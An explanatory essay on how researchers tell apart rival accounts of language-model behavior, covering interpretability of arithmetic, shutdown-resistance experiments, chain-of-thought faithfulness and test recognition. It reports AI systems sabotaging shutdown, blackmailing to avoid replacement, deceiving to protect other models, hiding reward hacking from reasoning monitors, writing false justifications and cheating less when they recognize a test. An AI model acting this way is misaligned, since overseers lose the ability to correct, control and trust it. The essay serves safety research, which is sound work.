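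## Rival accounts of why a language model acts as it does

A language model's explanation of why it gave an answer may fit the answer without describing what produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 and, when asked for its method, wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

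### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable replacement for the model, which approximates its calculations with 30 million features, and traced which features contributed to the answer. They found two parallel paths. One used only rough sizes, so a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other used last digits, so 6 and 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path carries a 1, but together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

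Both accounts predict 95, and they agree on every other sum as long as the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the right answer. To find out what each feature responded to, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They also traced the conversation in which the model had described carrying the 1, and found the same features behind its answer.

The researchers tested the last-digit path by intervening in a less obvious sum. The model was completing a reference to volume 36 of a journal, and it could get the year by adding 36 to 1959. It predicted 1995. When they replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

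This shows that the feature helps determine the last digit, but it isn't evidence against carrying. Since 9 + 9 is 18, which also carries a 1, the school method would give 1998 too. Swapping in 1 + 2 would distinguish the accounts. In the original sum, carrying would then give 83, because there would be no 1 to add to the tens, while the parallel paths should give 93. The evidence against carrying is therefore mainly the traced paths, in which the rough total comes from the rough sizes of the two numbers and not from their last digits.

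That evidence is good but indirect, because the replacement only approximates the model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The model's own account was also partly right, since it seems to have memorized the sums of single digits.

Another of their experiments distinguishes more clearly between two explanations. The model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which we would not expect if the model relied only on a memorized link. They also found signs of a direct link, so both explanations describe something in the model, but the link was too weak to keep the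 answer at Austin.

### Why models resisted being shut down

Researchers can sometimes distinguish between two accounts without looking inside the model. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous behavior in AI models, reported that some models sabotaged an attempt to shut them down while working through math problems. One explanation was a drive for self-preservation. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind suspected a simpler one, that the models had two conflicting instructions and no indication of which took priority.

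The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. On its third request, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model made the next request immediately. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the researchers told the model | Compliant runs |
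|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown until the warning | 7% |
| A shutdown message might appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| To shut down after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

In the runs outside the 7%, the model did not always sabotage the shutdown. It often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, which fits the idea that it was trying to finish the task.

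If the model had a strong drive for self-preservation, it should have resisted when it was about to be wiped, however clear the instructions were, and also after the math was done. It complied in both cases, as the conflicting instructions account predicted, so these results favor that account. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

The results do not rule out a weaker drive that clear instructions can override, or rare failures. A model that resists in 0.3% of runs has about a 5% chance of showing no resistance in 1,000 runs. When Palisade tried clarifying its own instructions, some resistance remained. The DeepMind researchers tested Palisade's wording and agreed that it worked less well than theirs. They concluded that behavior in this test depends too much on wording to reveal much about self-preservation.

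Critics objected that the two accounts are hardly rivals. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its math problems does so because staying on helps it reach its goal, as it would with almost any goal. An instruction that removes this behavior may not prevent other harmful actions that serve the model's goal. The DeepMind researchers did not claim that their wording would work everywhere, but one defender of their analysis replied that a goal from the prompt is much easier to control than one the model has in every conversation. Both kinds of goal could lead to harm, but the difference is worth preserving, and the experiment is evidence about it.

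Changing the prompt worked because the accounts predicted different behavior once the instructions no longer conflicted. The same approach fails for the sealed box, because the wheel and the lookup table would give the same results at every dial setting. Behavioral tests are enough when testers can create a situation where the accounts predict different behavior, and when the model will behave in that situation as it would outside a test.

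The result also doesn't carry over to every case of resistance. In an experiment by Anthropic, most models used blackmail to avoid replacement even when nobody had given them a goal and the replacement would have the same priorities. The OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) describes research in which models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro acted deceptively to keep other models from being shut down, without being told to. Conflicting instructions about math problems can't explain this behavior, though some other feature of the tests might.

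The DeepMind researchers also read the reasoning Gemini wrote before it acted. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply with an unannounced shutdown, this reasoning discussed whether the warning was part of the real challenge. The share was 89% among the failures after advance notice, which were fewer. This suggests that the model often treated the shutdown as a puzzle to solve, but the evidence is weaker if the written reasoning doesn't reflect what produced the behavior.

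### When the reasons on the page are not the cause

Claude's description of carrying the 1 came after its answer, so it can't have caused the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model takes in this text as it continues, so the text can affect what the model does next, though the chain of thought can still leave out something important.

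Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests of whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. Researchers added hints about the answers to test questions and looked for cases where a hint changed a model's answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for them.

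An omission is less serious than a false justification. Exame also reports a finding by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint counted as faithful on other measures. This is a fair criticism of the 25% and 39% as measures of faithfulness, but it doesn't help someone who is reading the reasoning to find out whether there was a hint.

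Training can also widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

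- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the written reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone judging the run by the model's words would have thought the penalty was working. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

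In a comparable run where the grader could not see the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often throughout. This comparison is the most useful part of the evidence because it makes it less likely that the model stopped mentioning shortcuts for some other reason, such as getting used to the tasks. Google says it avoids training its models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning.

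The penalty made the text weaker evidence, as Bayes' theorem shows. Suppose that half of a model's solutions use shortcuts and that its reasoning never mentions a shortcut the solution doesn't use. Before the training, a solution whose reasoning mentioned no shortcut would have had about a 10% chance of using one anyway. Afterward, the chance would have been about 27%, though the text would look the same to a reader.

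Even without a penalty, a model can write a convincing explanation of something it didn't do. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, most of which describe the method taught in school. It learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right, and nothing forced its explanation to match the method it learned. The explanation sounds right because it describes well how people add.

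Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, puts this in Lipton's terms. Developers train models to write text that people find compelling, which favors lovely explanations whether or not they are likely. Chacón Sartori tested models on two engineering tasks, tuning a compiler and choosing the settings for training a neural network. The rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations where the real causes were hard to observe, and 30 points lower where they were easy to observe. The confidence interval for the difference between these two gaps is wide, from 33 to 91 points, and the models were explaining the machines, not their own workings. But the explanations were equally coherent in both cases, so their coherence did not show which ones were correct.

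Plausible reasons can mislead a machine as well as a person. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of an earlier model's actions and missed 19% of the violations. When it could also read the earlier model's full reasoning, it missed 51%. OpenAI has not explained the difference or said how many records the comparison used. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped a monitor catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

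A model's written reasoning is useful evidence of why it acted, but it needs checking. When Anthropic investigates why models have sabotaged research, it compares their written reasoning with what happens in similar runs and in runs with parts of the setup removed. The aim is to distinguish a model that missed a harm from one that recognized the harm and went ahead, because the two need different safeguards.

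### Whether looking inside has been worth the effort

Changing the prompt can separate rival accounts of a model's behavior, and its written reasoning often helps. Researchers can also study the network's internals. Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for this, and linear probes are a much simpler one. With a basic probe for cats, for example, a researcher averages the model's activations on texts about cats, then checks how strongly new activations point in that direction. This tests for only one concept and leaves the rest of the model unexplained.

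Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that maps of a model's features "generally failed to outperform simpler methods" on practical tasks such as lie detection. It also reports that different teams mapping the same model got different results, and that features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. For example, a feature labeled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text.

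Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published its own negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now chooses problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and judges its methods by measurable progress on them. The shutdown analysis fits this approach, since the team used the simplest methods that could answer the question.

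Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team's main aim had been to understand fully how networks work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research that could improve safety now or within 6 to 18 months, including tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

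A description of a model's features can be true even if it detects lies no better than a probe does. A probe is built for one task, whereas a description of features is supposed to help with many, including tasks nobody had in mind when making it. But researchers who value the description for its usefulness have to show that it is useful for something, and on the tasks they have tried, it has mostly done worse than tools that take less compute. These results are also a reason to doubt that the network computes with these features, because a list of the parts it does use should have made at least some of the tasks easier.

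Some researchers still pursue fuller explanations. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they misread early evidence that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image-recognition network were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary design improvements that left the network's size and training data unchanged. If language models are similar, the disappointing results may be due to the autoencoders rather than the networks. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, researchers who know what each neuron responds to would still have to find out how the neurons produce a particular answer together.

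### When a model can recognize a test

The best argument for internal evidence is that a model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) placed two of Anthropic's models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of AI agents' behavior. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

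This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it illustrates the problem. "Fable 5.2 rarely cheats" and "Fable 5.2 rarely cheats when it recognizes a test" predict the same result in every test that the model recognizes, so passing more of those tests can't show which account is right. The two accounts are like networks that behave identically but work differently inside, except that the accounts predict different behavior as soon as people start using the model.

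Here too, changing the prompt exposed the difference. But adding a line that announces a test is easier than removing every clue that there is one. Exame reports on an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, this happened in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions analyzed from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. These figures leave out any suspicions the models didn't write down.

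Anthropic's researchers have tried to find the reasons a model doesn't write down. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some of the descriptions indicated that the model was treating its situation as a test, although it had not written this. In a separate benchmark, automated investigators with access to the method were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than those without it.

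The training rewards a description for helping to reconstruct the activation, which is a form of predictive fit, but doesn't directly reward it for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by other methods. Their evidence is also far from a complete mechanism, since it can indicate that a model represents its situation as a test without showing how the model came to represent it that way.

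Lindsey argues for monitoring models internally because their written reasoning may become less informative as they improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In such cases, a warning based on the model's internal activity would be valuable even if nobody could explain everything that led to it.

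Showing that a model behaves well because it recognizes a test takes more than finding that it represents being tested. The model might represent this and act honestly for some other reason, just as Llama represented the months on a circle but did not use the circle to add. Researchers would have to suppress the representation, leave the rest of the situation unchanged, and see whether the model cheats more. They would also need to suppress other representations of similar strength for comparison, because a disturbance of that size might change the model's behavior regardless of what was suppressed.
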